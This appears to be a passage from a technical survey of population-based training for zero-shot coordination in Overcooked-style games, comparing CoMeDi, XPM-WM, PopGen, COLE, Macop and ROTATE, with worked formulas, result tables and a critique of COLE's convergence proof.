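The handshake lowers the self-play score by 2 points, yet the policy that uses it has a higher value than the tomato cook. The population then looks varied but contains only onion cooks. Very few real partners would use the handshake, so $q_n$ is close to zero and the policy adds almost nothing to the population's coverage. The training objective doesn't account for this because it leaves out $q_n$.

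Such partners also make the second stage harder, because the new policy can only score well if it happens to produce the right signal while exploring. Rahman and colleagues still argue against ruling them out in advance, because a real teammate could conceivably play that way. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the goal of serving people, who do not usually end a game because of a misplaced plate, but it makes sense if any partner is possible.

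### Mixed-play in CoMeDi

CoMeDi, the method that Sarkar and colleagues proposed, removes the advantage of a handshake. It trains one policy at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen. For the new policy $n$, it finds the earlier policy $j^*$ with which $n$ scores highest, then maximises

$$w(n,n) - \alpha\,w(n,j^*) + \beta\,w_M(n,j^*).$$

The last term is the mixed-play score. A mixed-play game begins with a phase of random length in which the program picks actions sometimes from self-play and sometimes from cross-play. It then switches to self-play without telling the players, and only the points after the switch count. A player who sees the plate still on the counter can't tell whether the partner is a stranger or the game is about to continue in self-play. Sabotage would lower the score in the second case, so a large enough $\beta$ removes the incentive for it.

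Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score well if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first policy learned to play much like a scripted partner with a bias to the right, so the second policy ideally had to suit a partner with a bias to the left. The table gives its results for different values of $\beta$:

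| $\beta$ | Self-play | With the first policy | Games in which a player stepped off | With the left-biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the new policy sometimes jumped off the line when paired with the first policy. At $\beta = 0.5$ it played perfectly with a copy of itself and did best with the left-biased partner. At $\beta = 1$ it matched the first policy's moves exactly in 24 per cent of the games, so too much mixed-play brings back the duplicates that the cross-play penalty is supposed to prevent.

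CoMeDi trains its final agent to play well with a copy of itself and, at the same time, to imitate what every policy in the population does in self-play, so the agent is not strictly a best response to the population. It learns from examples of each convention in which both players follow it, but gets no direct training with a partner who follows it imperfectly.

In Coordination Ring, 25 people played with four agents. The CoMeDi agent scored 3.68 on average. An agent trained the same way but without mixed-play scored 2.48, ADAP scored 2.24, and plain self-play scored 2.08. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25.

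Sarkar and colleagues also compared 5,000 situations from the games with people to the eight learned conventions, and 2,349 of them clearly matched one convention. Half of these matched the first convention, the plain self-play policy, which 20 of the 25 people followed more than any other. Yet plain self-play was the worst partner of the four, so CoMeDi's advantage is unlikely to come only from having learned the conventions people use most. As Sarkar and colleagues suggest, its agent probably also coped better when people departed from those conventions.

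### Partners from a world model

Training partners to be incompatible takes many games, because each new policy must keep playing with all the earlier ones. If self-play needs $b$ games per update, LIPO needs $bm$ with $m$ policies in the population, and CoMeDi needs $b(m+1)$. The total number of games therefore grows roughly with the square of the population's size.

In 2025, Loo and colleagues reduced the number of real games this training needs by using a world model, a neural network that predicts how a game will continue. Their method, XPM-WM, trains the world model together with an ordinary self-play policy. Each further partner then learns mostly from games simulated by the model, with a constant number of real games per update to keep the model accurate. Some simulated self-play games start from positions reached with a stranger. These games serve the same purpose as mixed-play, because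 a policy that has ruined its position with a stranger may have to continue from there with a copy of itself.

The first policy took between 20 and 80 million game steps, depending on the kitchen, but each later one took only 2 to 4 million in the five standard kitchens. The same approach worked about as well as the original for fictitious co-play, with 6.18 dishes per game compared with 5.97. For MEP, however, the average fell from 6.25 dishes to 3.38. Loo and colleagues suspect that errors build up when the model must predict both the game and the bonus for variety.

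They measured sabotage with a landmark game that ends early if a player leaves the area. LIPO's policies left in 59 per cent of cross-play games on average, CoMeDi's in 9 per cent and the new method's in 1 per cent. Some of LIPO's early endings may have been due to poor play rather than sabotage, because its policies averaged only 2.12 points in self-play, compared with 30.67 for CoMeDi's. CoMeDi's eighth policy was far worse than its average, ending 57 per cent of its games with the earlier policies by leaving the area.

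This test used a version of the method that knew the game's exact rules instead of learning a world model. The Overcooked results give some reason to doubt the full method. Across the five kitchens, its partners served 12.36 dishes in self-play and 0.42 in cross-play, the widest gap of the three methods. In Cramped Room, the figures were 10.23 and 0.43. Either cook can do every job in that kitchen, and Gessler and colleagues found practically no gap between separately trained self-play agents. Two competent cooks who together serve less than half a dish must be blocking each other or have stopped working. That could be sabotage or helplessness in unfamiliar situations, but it does not look like a clash between two sensible ways to divide the work.

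The agents trained with these partners were about equally good. Loo and colleagues tested each with new partners from all three methods:

| Test partners from | Agent trained with LIPO | Agent trained with CoMeDi | Agent trained with XPM-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| CoMeDi | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| XPM-WM | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |
| Average | 5.66 | 5.11 | 5.80 |

The new method's small lead comes entirely from test partners of its own kind. With the other two groups, the LIPO agent did better. In games with 40 people, all three agents had similar scores but different weaknesses. With people who seldom put soup on plates, the XPM-WM agent served 0.43 fewer dishes than its average and the CoMeDi agent 1.87 fewer. With people who seldom picked up onions, the XPM-WM agent served 1.33 fewer and the CoMeDi agent 0.44 fewer.

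LIPO's agent did as well as the others even though LIPO is the method most prone to sabotage. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, by contrast, mixed-play made a large difference. One possible reason is how the two studies trained their final agents in the second stage. Sarkar and colleagues' agent imitated the population and could have copied its harmful behavior along with its conventions. Loo and colleagues instead trained a policy with memory by reinforcement learning, which does not reward copying a partner that sabotages the game.

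### PopGen and partners written as code

PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from written descriptions of behaviours. A language model reads an account of the game and proposes about twice as many behaviours as needed, such as that of a cook who specialises in putting onions into pots. In a second request, it merges these into the best set. Another model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the average distance between these lists measures the set's variety. Two routes round the same kitchen should therefore count as one behaviour if their descriptions are the same.

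The language model next writes each behaviour as a short program that controls a player. A model that can interpret images checks whether the program's play matches the description. If too few games pass, another model suggests corrections, for up to five attempts. Writing a program took about 8 seconds, compared with about 48 minutes to train a partner on a reward function written by a language model. The programs also followed their descriptions more often, in 66 per cent of test games compared with 43 per cent for the trained partners.

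In the second stage, an agent trains with these partners by reinforcement learning, using MEP's sampling to give difficult partners more games. Teiletche and colleagues compared it with four other agents in Overcooked's Large Room, where a cook must start the pot after filling it. All the populations had four partners, except that fictitious co-play had twelve. The test partners were four scripts written without a language model. The table shows how often each agent did certain jobs per game, depending on its partner:

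| Agent trained with | Soups served, partner fills and starts pots | Soups served, partner only fills pots | Onions added, partner only serves | Pots started, partner only serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 8.14 | 0.72 | 5.18 | 4.85 |
| Final self-play policies | 5.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEP | 2.05 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| CoMeDi | 1.91 | 0.03 | 12.83 | 4.16 |

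The PopGen agent took over whichever jobs its partner left undone. The agent trained with final self-play policies could serve soup if someone else did all the earlier steps. With a partner who filled the pots but never started them, it fetched a dish 22 times per game and never pressed start. It did almost nothing with a partner who only served.

With a partner who only served and left the cooking to the agent, CoMeDi's agent scored 141 points and the PopGen agent scored 53. This may be because CoMeDi's agent added about three onions for every pot it started, as the standard recipe requires, while the PopGen agent added about one. With the partner who filled and started the pots, the PopGen agent scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81.

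Averaged over the four partners, PopGen's agent scored 120.9 points and CoMeDi's 86.3, with standard deviations across five runs of 59 and 31. With the worst partner in each run, PopGen's agent averaged 31.2 points, but with a standard deviation of 44.6, so the good result depends on some of the runs. CoMeDi's scored 11.2 on the same measure, with hardly any variation. Across all four games in the study, Teiletche and colleagues count 14 of 16 test partners as doing best with PopGen's agent. Ties affect this count as they do the counts in a preference graph, and two of the 14 are exact ties in the published scores.

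The comparison with fictitious co-play is less informative than the zeros suggest. Teiletche and colleagues rewarded intermediate steps as well as deliveries, and about 80 per cent of their self-play pairs' actions were fetching onions and putting them into pots. Deliveries made up less than 1 per cent of actions for each of the 20 self-play policies, whereas self-play policies in other studies of Overcooked regularly serve ten or more soups per game. An agent trained with such partners lacks both competent and varied examples.

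In a separate experiment, Teiletche and colleagues isolated the effect of variety by always using eight training partners but making some of them copies, so that the number of distinct behaviours ranged from one to eight. With one or two behaviours, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score was higher, reaching as much as 39 points on average. The average score improved by 34 per cent when they added the fourth behaviour and changed little after that.

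The training and test partners were all scripts, with no human participants, which may make the test easier than it would be with learned policies or humans. The population also stays fixed while the agent trains, so if the agent fails with a kind of partner that the language model did not propose, that kind is never added. Teiletche and colleagues suggest generating new behaviours during training to target the agent's current weaknesses.

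## Training against the partners with whom cooperation fails

Maximum entropy training gives difficult partners more games, but it can only choose among partners whose policies the developer froze beforehand. Li and colleagues' COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning) framework lets the population grow during training. In every generation, it recalculates which members cooperate badly and aims to train more with them.

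### One generation of COLE

Each generation adds one policy to the population in four steps:

1. A simulator pairs the newest policy with every member of the population, including a copy of itself, and enters the average scores in the payoff matrix.
2. A solver turns the matrix into a probability $\phi(p)$ for each policy $p$. This is the incompatibility distribution, which should be higher for policies that cooperate badly with the rest.
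3. A trainer starts from the newest policy $s$ and improves it by reinforcement learning, with partners drawn from $\phi$.
4. The improved policy joins the population.

In step 3, the trainer tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(s,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\phi}[w(s,p)] + \alpha\,w(s,s).$$

Maximising the first term alone would give a best response to the partners from $\phi$. The second is the self-play score, which Li and colleagues include to help the policy work with skilled partners. In the version they prefer, a quarter of the training data comes from self-play and the rest from games with partners drawn from $\phi$. (The printed algorithm draws partners from $\phi$ and then multiplies each score by $\phi(p)$ again. That would count $\phi$ twice, so the formula above is probably what they meant.)

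The new policy's preference centrality $\eta$ should be among the $k$ lowest in the population. However, the published settings specify ten updates per generation, each based on 48,000 game steps, and give no value for $k$, so it is unclear whether the program checks the rank.

Training took between 60 and 80 generations, depending on the kitchen. Once the population exceeds 50 policies, the program deletes one of the ten oldest at random. After 80 generations, it has deleted at least 30 policies, and any unusual habits they had are no longer part of the agent's training.

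COLE's partners are mostly earlier versions of the agent. The solver changes how often each one appears in training, but no step rewards producing a new kind of partner.

### The reward solver

Li and colleagues describe two solvers. The simpler one adds up each policy's scores, giving extra weight to unpopular policies, and then inverts the totals so that policies with low totals get high probabilities.

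The weights come from PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A page gets a high PageRank if many pages link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks high. Li and colleagues use a weighted variant. If $I_u$ and $O_u$ are the incoming and outgoing degrees of policy $u$, its rank is

$$r(u) = (1-d) + d\sum_{v \to u} r(v)\,\frac{I_u}{\sum_{v\to p} I_p}\,\frac{O_u}{\sum_{v\to p} O_p}, \qquad d = 0.85.$$

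The outer sum covers every policy $v$ that points to $u$, and the inner sums cover every policy $p$ that $v$ points to. The calculations below assume that a degree is the sum of the scores on the edges. If it were the number of edges, all the ranks would be equal, because every policy in the game graph points to every other.

The weight of a policy is $\sigma(u) = 1/r(u)$, which is large for unpopular policies. The solver then calculates

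$$R_i = \sum_j \sigma(i)\,\sigma(j)\,w(i,j), \qquad x_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}, \qquad \phi_i = \frac{1-x_i}{n-1}.$$

Take the onion cooks O and O′ and the tomato cook T from the earlier payoff matrix, where each scores 100 with its own kind and 10 with the other. Without the PageRank weights, $R_i$ is just the sum of a row in the payoff matrix:

| | O | O′ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 210 | 210 | 120 |
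| Share of the total, $x_i$ | 38.9% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| $\phi_i$ without PageRank weights | 30.6% | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| PageRank weight $\sigma(i)$ | 4.30 | 4.30 | 5.65 |
| $\phi_i$ with PageRank weights | 33.0% | 33.0% | 34.1% |

Without the weights, the tomato cook gets 38.9 per cent of the games, compared with 33.3 per cent under equal sampling, but the weights almost eliminate this advantage. The factor $\sigma(j)$ makes sense because it gives a policy more credit for scoring well with an unpopular partner. But $\sigma(i)$ raises a policy's total when the policy itself is unpopular, and the inversion turns that higher total into fewer games.

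The sums also include self-play. If T scored 200 with its own copy but still only 10 with each of the others, its sum of 220 would be the highest of the three, and it would get the fewest games even without the weights. A specialist that plays very well with itself can therefore look like a cooperative partner.

### The Shapley solver

The other solver, which Li and colleagues use in their main algorithm, replaces the sum of scores with the Shapley value. This is a way of dividing what a group achieves among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time in random order, and record how much the value of the group changes when member $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average change over all possible orders:

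$$SV(i) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \Big[v\big(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^\pi\big)\Big].$$

Here $v(C)$ is the value of group $C$, and $P_i^\pi$ contains the members that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. In COLE, $v(C)$ is the average of $\sigma(i)\sigma(j)w(i,j)$ over all pairs in the group, including each policy paired with itself.

Leave out the PageRank weights again, and let T join the two onion cooks:

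- If T comes first, the value of the group rises from 0 to 100.
- If T comes second, the value falls from 100 to 55, the average of 100, 10, 10 and 100.
- If T comes last, the value falls from 100 to 60.

Each position is equally likely, so T's Shapley value is $(100 - 45 - 40)/3 = 5$. The same calculation gives 27.5 for each onion cook, and the three values add up to 60, the value of the whole group. After the inversion, T gets 45.8 per cent of the games. This is more than under the reward solver because the Shapley value includes the drop in the average when T joins.

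Fifty policies can join in about $3 \times 10^{64}$ orders, so the program averages over a random sample of them. Li and colleagues say this still takes a lot of computation and give that as their reason for limiting the population to 50.

The PageRank weights cause a bigger problem here than in the reward solver. With the weights from the table, T's share drops from 45.8 to 22.0 per cent and each onion cook gets 39.0 per cent, so the hard partner appears less often than under equal sampling. This is one small example, calculated from the printed formulas. Li and colleagues found that the weights raised scores with the human proxy. Their program may calculate the weights differently, or the weights may help for another reason.

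### How strongly the sampling favours hard partners

The reward solver has a built-in limit. If no score is negative, each share $x_i$ is at least 0, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{1-x_i}{n-1} \le \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

With three policies, the limit is 50 per cent. With 50 policies, it is $1/49$, or 2.04 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under equal sampling. Even a partner with whom nobody ever scores a point gets only 2 per cent more games than under equal sampling. If maximum entropy training sampled 50 partners in proportion to their difficulty rank, the hardest would get 3.9 per cent of the games.

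Near the end of training, the reward version of COLE therefore comes close to maximising the average score over the population, apart from the self-play term. The problem with the minority of tomato cooks then returns, because policy M has a higher average than the onion specialist O only if more than 4/9 of the partners cook tomatoes. With equal sampling, a population of 50 would need at least 23 tomato cooks. The reward solver could lower that number to 22 at best.

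The limit doesn't apply to the Shapley solver, because Shapley values can be negative. If T in the example scored only 60 with its own copy, its Shapley value would be about −13 and it would get 61.8 per cent of the games. If it scored 0, it would get 91 per cent, even though it might simply be incompetent.

Negative values can also break the formula. Suppose one policy scores 100 with a copy of itself, and two others score 0 with every partner. Without PageRank weights, the competent policy gets a "probability" of −1.54, and each of the others gets 1.27. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, which could plausibly arise early in training, when most policies cannot yet cook.

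COLE then adds an exploration bonus to $\phi$. It comes from a family of methods called upper confidence bounds, which favour options that a program has rarely tried. If $N(u)$ is the number of times the trainer has used partner $u$, the adjusted value is

$$\hat\phi(u) = \phi(u) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(i)}}{1+N(u)}.$$

Li and colleagues added the bonus so that the trainer would not keep using the same few uncooperative partners. They use the result as a sampling probability, so the values must first be rescaled to add up to 1. Their settings do not include $c$, but the bonus can have a large effect. Suppose that $c = 0.01$, 49 partners have each appeared 20 times, a newcomer has not appeared yet, and $\phi$ is 2 per cent for all 50. The newcomer's probability is about 16 per cent at first and falls quickly as the trainer uses the newcomer.

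The bonus favours new partners, whether or not they are hard to work with. If $\phi$ often selects a hard partner, that partner's count rises and its bonus shrinks. In a large population, the bonus can therefore far outweigh the small differences the reward solver allows.

### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues also give a proof that COLE converges to a "local best-preferred strategy", a policy with $\eta = 0$. The proof considers the $k$ policies with the lowest $\eta$ in each generation $t$ and follows the highest value in this group, $h_t$. It assumes that every new policy ranks among the $k$ lowest. The newcomer then pushes out the worst member of the group, so $h_t$ must fall. This means that $h_t = \beta_{t-1}h_{t-1}$ for some factor $\beta_{t-1}$ below 1, and after $t$ generations

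$$h_t = h_0\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\beta_i.$$

Li and colleagues conclude that $h_t$ approaches 0. The objections below come from working through these steps, not from a published critique.

First, a product of factors below 1 need not approach 0. For example, the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approaches 1/2. The proof would need all the factors to stay below some fixed number less than 1, and it doesn't show that they do.

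$h_t$ does not have to fall either. The proof treats the older policies' $\eta$ values as fixed, but these change whenever a newcomer attracts edges that used to point elsewhere. In the ideal four-policy process described earlier, every newcomer has $\eta = 0$, yet for $k = 2$, $h_t$ rises from 0 with two policies to 0.5 with three and 0.67 with four.

For any $k$ of 2 or more, $h_t$ cannot approach 0 at all. If there are no ties, $n$ policies have only $n$ incoming edges between them, so at least one of the $k$ policies in the group has no more than $n/k$. Therefore

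$$h_t \ge 1 - \frac{n}{k(n-1)}.$$

With 50 policies, this lower bound is 0.49 for $k = 2$ and 0.80 for $k = 5$. It gets higher as $k$ grows.

The theorem itself is false as stated, because its assumption can hold in every generation without the newcomers' $\eta$ approaching 0. Suppose training alternates between onion cooks and tomato cooks. Each new cook is a slightly better partner for its own kind than any before it, but always scores 10 with the other kind. Apart from possible ties at the start, each newcomer has at least as many incoming edges as any other policy, so it ranks first or joint first. But its incoming edges come only from its own kind, so its $\eta$ stays near one half. In a population of 50, every newcomer still gets almost nothing done with 25 of the others.

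Li and colleagues also derive a convergence rate they call Q-sublinear, meaning that the ratio between successive values of $\eta$ approaches 1, so each generation brings proportionally less improvement. In the alternating example the ratio also approaches 1, but $\eta$ does not approach 0. A ratio approaching 1 therefore describes the speed of convergence only once convergence has been proved.

The remaining claim, that a new policy has an $\eta$ of 0 if it is the best partner for all the others, is nearly a definition. Experiments must determine whether COLE produces such policies. Li and colleagues warn that the result depends on $k$. They expect slow convergence if $k$ is too large. If it is too small, the trainer may not produce policies that rank high enough, which can make learning fail.

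### Creating partners the agent cannot work with

COLE can only choose among existing partners. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, instead train new partners to be incompatible with the current agent. Their method, Macop, alternates between creating such partners and training the agent to work with them.

Let $B(p)$ be the score that partner $p$ reaches with its best response. For a current agent $s$, the new partners $p_1,\dots,p_m$ maximise

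$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big[B(p_i) - a\,w(s,p_i)\big] + b\,D,$$

where $D$ measures how differently the partners act, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Each partner should do well with somebody but badly with the agent. When $a = 1$, the expression in brackets is the agent's regret with that partner.

Macop trains a modified copy of each existing partner, which doubles the population, and then discards half. It first removes partners with the lowest $B(p)$, then those with whom the agent already scores highest.

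The agent trains with the remaining partners one at a time, without access to earlier ones. To keep it from forgetting them, Macop uses a neural network with one shared body and several output layers, called heads. Macop trains a new head for each partner and keeps that head only if it does clearly better with the partner than all the existing heads. Finished heads stay fixed, and a penalty discourages large changes to the shared body.

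In a game with three prey, three of the first four partner teams hunted the first and one hunted the second. In the next round, Macop found a team that hunted the third. Training ended after seven rounds with 28 partner teams but only 10 heads, so many teams did not need a separate head.

Training stops when the agent's lowest score with a new set of partners is close enough to what those partners achieve with their best responses. Meeting this condition shows only that the search found no further difficult partners, though Yuan and colleagues take it to mean that training has covered the possible partners. In the hunting game, the agent met the condition in the second round, and training continued only because Yuan and colleagues required at least four rounds.

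They compared Macop with other methods in eight scenarios from four games. The scores below are average improvements over an agent that trains with Macop's partners in sequence but has no protection against forgetting:

| Method | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Macop | 60.4% |
| TrajeDi, a population trained to act differently | 42.3% |
| LIPO | 36.3% |
| Fictitious co-play | 25.8% |
| Macop with a single head | 8.9% |
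| Macop with a randomly chosen head | −0.3% |

Macop had the highest average in six scenarios and came within 0.02 of the best in the other two. But before the test, it plays a few games with the new partner using each of its heads and keeps the best one, which would be awkward with a person and doesn't fit zero-shot coordination. Without this selection, the advantage disappears, as the last row of the table shows. The test partners also came from the training populations of all the methods in the comparison, so each method had already trained with some of them.

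### Regret without sabotage

A partner can produce high regret without following an unfamiliar convention. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot cook that works competently until its teammate comes too close, then stands still for the rest of the episode. A teammate that keeps away can score highly, but an agent that comes near scores almost nothing. The regret is therefore large, although the agent has nothing left to learn once the robot has stopped.

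Macop measures regret only from the start of a game, so its objective can reward partners like this. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of Macop and methods such as LIPO. Their method, ROTATE, also trains partners to maximise the agent's regret, but measures regret from positions throughout the game.

If $B_x(p)$ is the best score anyone could still reach with partner $p$ from position $x$, and $w_x(s,p)$ is what the agent would score from there, their objective amounts to

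$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim XP}\big[(1+\lambda_1)B_x(p) - w_x(s,p)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim SP}\big[(1+\lambda_2)B_x(p) - w_x(s,p)\big].$$

The first term uses positions from games between the partner and the agent ($XP$), and the second uses positions from games between the partner and its best response ($SP$). Once the robot stops, nobody can score, so $B_x(p)$ and the regret are both 0. The robot would get a higher value if it still cooperated with someone who knew how to work with it.

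To estimate these terms, the program either restarts games from stored positions or replaces one player partway through, much like mixed-play in CoMeDi.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ reward competence. Wang and colleagues prove that if the highest possible value of $B$, averaged over positions, is 100 and the agent's lowest possible score is 0, then setting both weights to 1 guarantees an average $B_x(p)$ of at least 50 for any partner that maximises the objective. The average is over the positions that occur in training, so the guarantee doesn't rule out sabotage in some of them.

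One test of the idea used a five-round game in which two players score 1 point if they choose the same side of a coin. Either player can also choose sabotage, which subtracts 1 point and ends the game. Partners trained to maximise regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any of the 341.

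ROTATE keeps every partner it has created and trains the agent with all of them equally often. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid concentrating on the worst cases. If conflicting conventions make some regret unavoidable, as in the corridor, extra practice with whichever partner is currently harder would achieve little. By this argument, the nearly equal sampling of COLE's reward solver may do less harm than the solver's purpose suggests. ROTATE, however, challenges the agent by creating new partners, so if the agent forgets how to handle a convention, the next partner can exploit that weakness again.

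Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six methods, including COLE, in a foraging game and the five standard Overcooked kitchens. All the methods trained for the same number of game steps. Each agent then played with 9 to 13 partners per game, which came from ordinary reinforcement learning, BRDiv and hand-written scripts. Scores were measured relative to the best known score with each partner, and ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six games.

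The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where training with partners that simply minimised the agent's score worked best. An agent that learns to ignore a hostile partner can still do well there. The same method had the lowest score in the foraging game and in Forced Coordination, which both require cooperation.

CoMeDi was the strongest of the older methods and came close to ROTATE in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Its high averages there came mainly from its scores with the partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas ROTATE's scores were more even across partners. Without the stored partners, ROTATE did worse in every game except Asymmetric Advantages.

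Making the training partners more cooperative did not always help. In Counter Circuit, ROTATE did best with unfamiliar partners at medium values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, while in the foraging game higher values were better. A developer therefore has to tune these weights for each game. ROTATE also needs a lot of computation, because it trains a new partner and that partner's best response from scratch in every round. If the best response is not trained well enough, the estimate of $B_x(p)$ is too low, and ROTATE may miss a partner with whom the agent could do much better.

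## Test results for COLE and its extension to larger teams

COLE's convergence theorem is false as stated, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. In the five standard Overcooked kitchens, Li and colleagues compared COLE with self-play, fictitious co-play (FCP), maximum entropy training (MEP) and population-based training (PBT), in which several agents learn by playing with each other. Unless noted, the results below are for COLE with the Shapley solver.

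### Scores with the human proxy

Li and colleagues trained COLE with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% self-play and tested each resulting agent with the human proxy. They chose 25% (1:3), which did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Training without self-play (0:4) did better in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, although all four mixes had similar averages in Forced Coordination.

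COLE scored higher than the other methods in every kitchen when paired with the proxy. In Asymmetric Advantages, the other methods scored only about a third as much from the left side as from the right, while COLE averaged 142 points from the left and 155 from the right.

This comparison somewhat favours COLE, because Li and colleagues used the same proxy to choose the mix and to compare the methods. The rivals may also have been weak. In Asymmetric Advantages, Yu and colleagues' fictitious co-play agent scored far more with a model of human play than COLE did with the proxy. The two studies may have used different human models and versions of the game, so this doesn't show that fictitious co-play is the better method, but it suggests that results depend heavily on who implements the rivals.

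### Scores with other trained agents

Because the proxy plays only moderately well, Li and colleagues also tested the agents with "expert" partners, which were the best agents they had trained with each method. The table shows each agent's average score with the others when the COLE agent had one quarter of self-play in its training:

| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
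|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 212.80 | 178.80 | 166.32 | 86.40 | 105.84 |
| MEP | 196.83 | 179.83 | 124.67 | 38.00 | 76.67 |
| FCP | 207.17 | 172.17 | 144.00 | 62.33 | 46.50 |
| PBT | 209.83 | 161.50 | 158.83 | 70.33 | 64.00 |
| Self-play | 165.67 | 108.17 | 133.33 | 61.50 | 65.67 |

With one quarter self-play, COLE scored highest in four of the five kitchens and came within about a point of MEP in the fifth. Its lead was 29 points in Counter Circuit but only 3 in Cramped Room. Li and colleagues call COLE's scores in these four kitchens "significantly higher", yet they dismiss a 4-point difference in Asymmetric Advantages as within the margin of error. They give no error estimates for either claim.

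The next table shows the same test with a COLE agent that had no self-play in its training:

| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 169.76 | 182.80 | 118.08 | 46.40 | 90.72 |
| MEP | 178.83 | 179.83 | 130.67 | 79.33 | 21.33 |
| FCP | 199.83 | 175.50 | 142.67 | 50.50 | 60.33 |
| PBT | 198.50 | 164.83 | 106.83 | 61.33 | 48.33 |
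| Self-play | 153.00 | 108.17 | 132.00 | 58.33 | 44.17 |

When trained without self-play, COLE led in two kitchens and fell well behind in the other three. Li and colleagues say it fell behind because the solver often picks weak partners, and an agent that practises mostly with them stops improving. This agent also scored much less in self-play than the 1:3 agent, and less than some of the rivals. The problem may get worse as training continues, since each new COLE agent later becomes a training partner.

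One recorded game illustrates the difficulty. The PBT agent was holding a plate and trying to fetch a soup, but the COLE agent, which was trying to get a plate, stood in its way for about 11 seconds. The PBT agent took another 7 seconds to reach the pots, so the pair lost 18 seconds of a one-minute game. Li and colleagues did not see this blocking with the 1:3 agent.

#### How far to trust the comparison

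The averages in each column of these tables come from different sets of partners. COLE plays with the four rivals, while MEP, for example, plays with the other three rivals and COLE. This is less unfair than it looks. The score of COLE and MEP together counts towards both averages, so it cancels out when we compare them:

$$\bar w_{\text{COLE}} - \bar w_{\text{MEP}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p}\big[w(\text{COLE},p) - w(\text{MEP},p)\big],$$

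where $p$ runs over the self-play, PBT and FCP agents. If every pairing counts equally, COLE's lead over MEP in Counter Circuit corresponds to 39 points with each of these three partners, or about two soups per game.

The main weakness is that each comparison depends on only three partners, all trained by the same researchers, so a few unusual agents could change the ranking.

The second table also seems to contain a mistake. Only the COLE agent changes between the two tables, so in each kitchen the four rivals' averages should together rise by as much as COLE's average. This holds to within about 6 points in the first three kitchens. But in Forced Coordination, the rivals' averages fall by a total of 17 points while COLE's rises by 40, and in Counter Circuit they rise by a total of 79 while COLE's rises by 15. Swapping MEP's scores for these two kitchens in the second table, 79.33 and 21.33,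 makes the changes match to within 6 points in both. The table therefore probably has the two scores reversed, in which case COLE without self-play was second to last in Forced Coordination, not last. This doesn't affect the 1:3 results.

Training was also unequal. Li and colleagues gave MEP a population of 5, as in the original MEP paper, while COLE kept up to 50 policies. These numbers are not directly comparable, because MEP's five partners learn side by side and COLE's fifty are mostly successive versions of one agent. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of game steps. Li and colleagues' settings list 29 to 38 million steps per kitchen for COLE but no totals for the rival methods. Wang and colleagues equalised the steps in their later test, where COLE mostly scored lower than ROTATE.

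Most importantly for cooperative incompatibility, the tables contain only averages, not scores with individual partners. COLE's 86.40 in Forced Coordination could mean about 86 points with each of the four partners, or about 115 with three of them and almost nothing with the fourth.

### The two solvers and the ablations

In the journal version, Li and colleagues compared the two solvers by training five agents with each and testing them with the human proxy. The table shows the average of both starting positions, with the published measure of spread in brackets:

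| Kitchen | Reward solver | Shapley solver |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 133.2 (14.4) | 146.0 (8.3) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 157.6 (26.2) | 148.8 (27.3) |
| Coordination Ring | 98.4 (19.8) | 128.8 (18.1) |
| Forced Coordination | 24.4 (20.6) | 46.4 (16.9) |
| Counter Circuit | 57.6 (11.8) | 82.0 (9.8) |

Li and colleagues label the numbers in brackets as standard errors, but they are almost certainly standard deviations. The values for the left and right positions combine into the printed overall values exactly as standard deviations do. With five agents per solver, the standard error for each position would be less than half the standard deviation. If so, the Shapley solver is clearly better in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Its advantage in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination is less certain, although the score in Forced Coordination nearly doubled. The reward solver's lead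 in Asymmetric Advantages could easily be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that COLE benefits from choosing its partners carefully, because the reward solver comes close to equal sampling. But Li and colleagues did not test COLE with exactly equal sampling and everything else unchanged. That test would show directly whether training more with difficult partners helps.

Li and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the method, one without the PageRank weights in the Shapley solver and one without the exploration bonus. The full method did better than both in the Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens. They contradict themselves about Asymmetric Advantages, which they first name as the kitchen where the weights help most and then list among those where the full and reduced versions perform about equally.

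In the earlier worked example, the PageRank weights made hard partners appear less often. If they do the same in real training, the weights' benefit must come from something other than extra practice with those partners.

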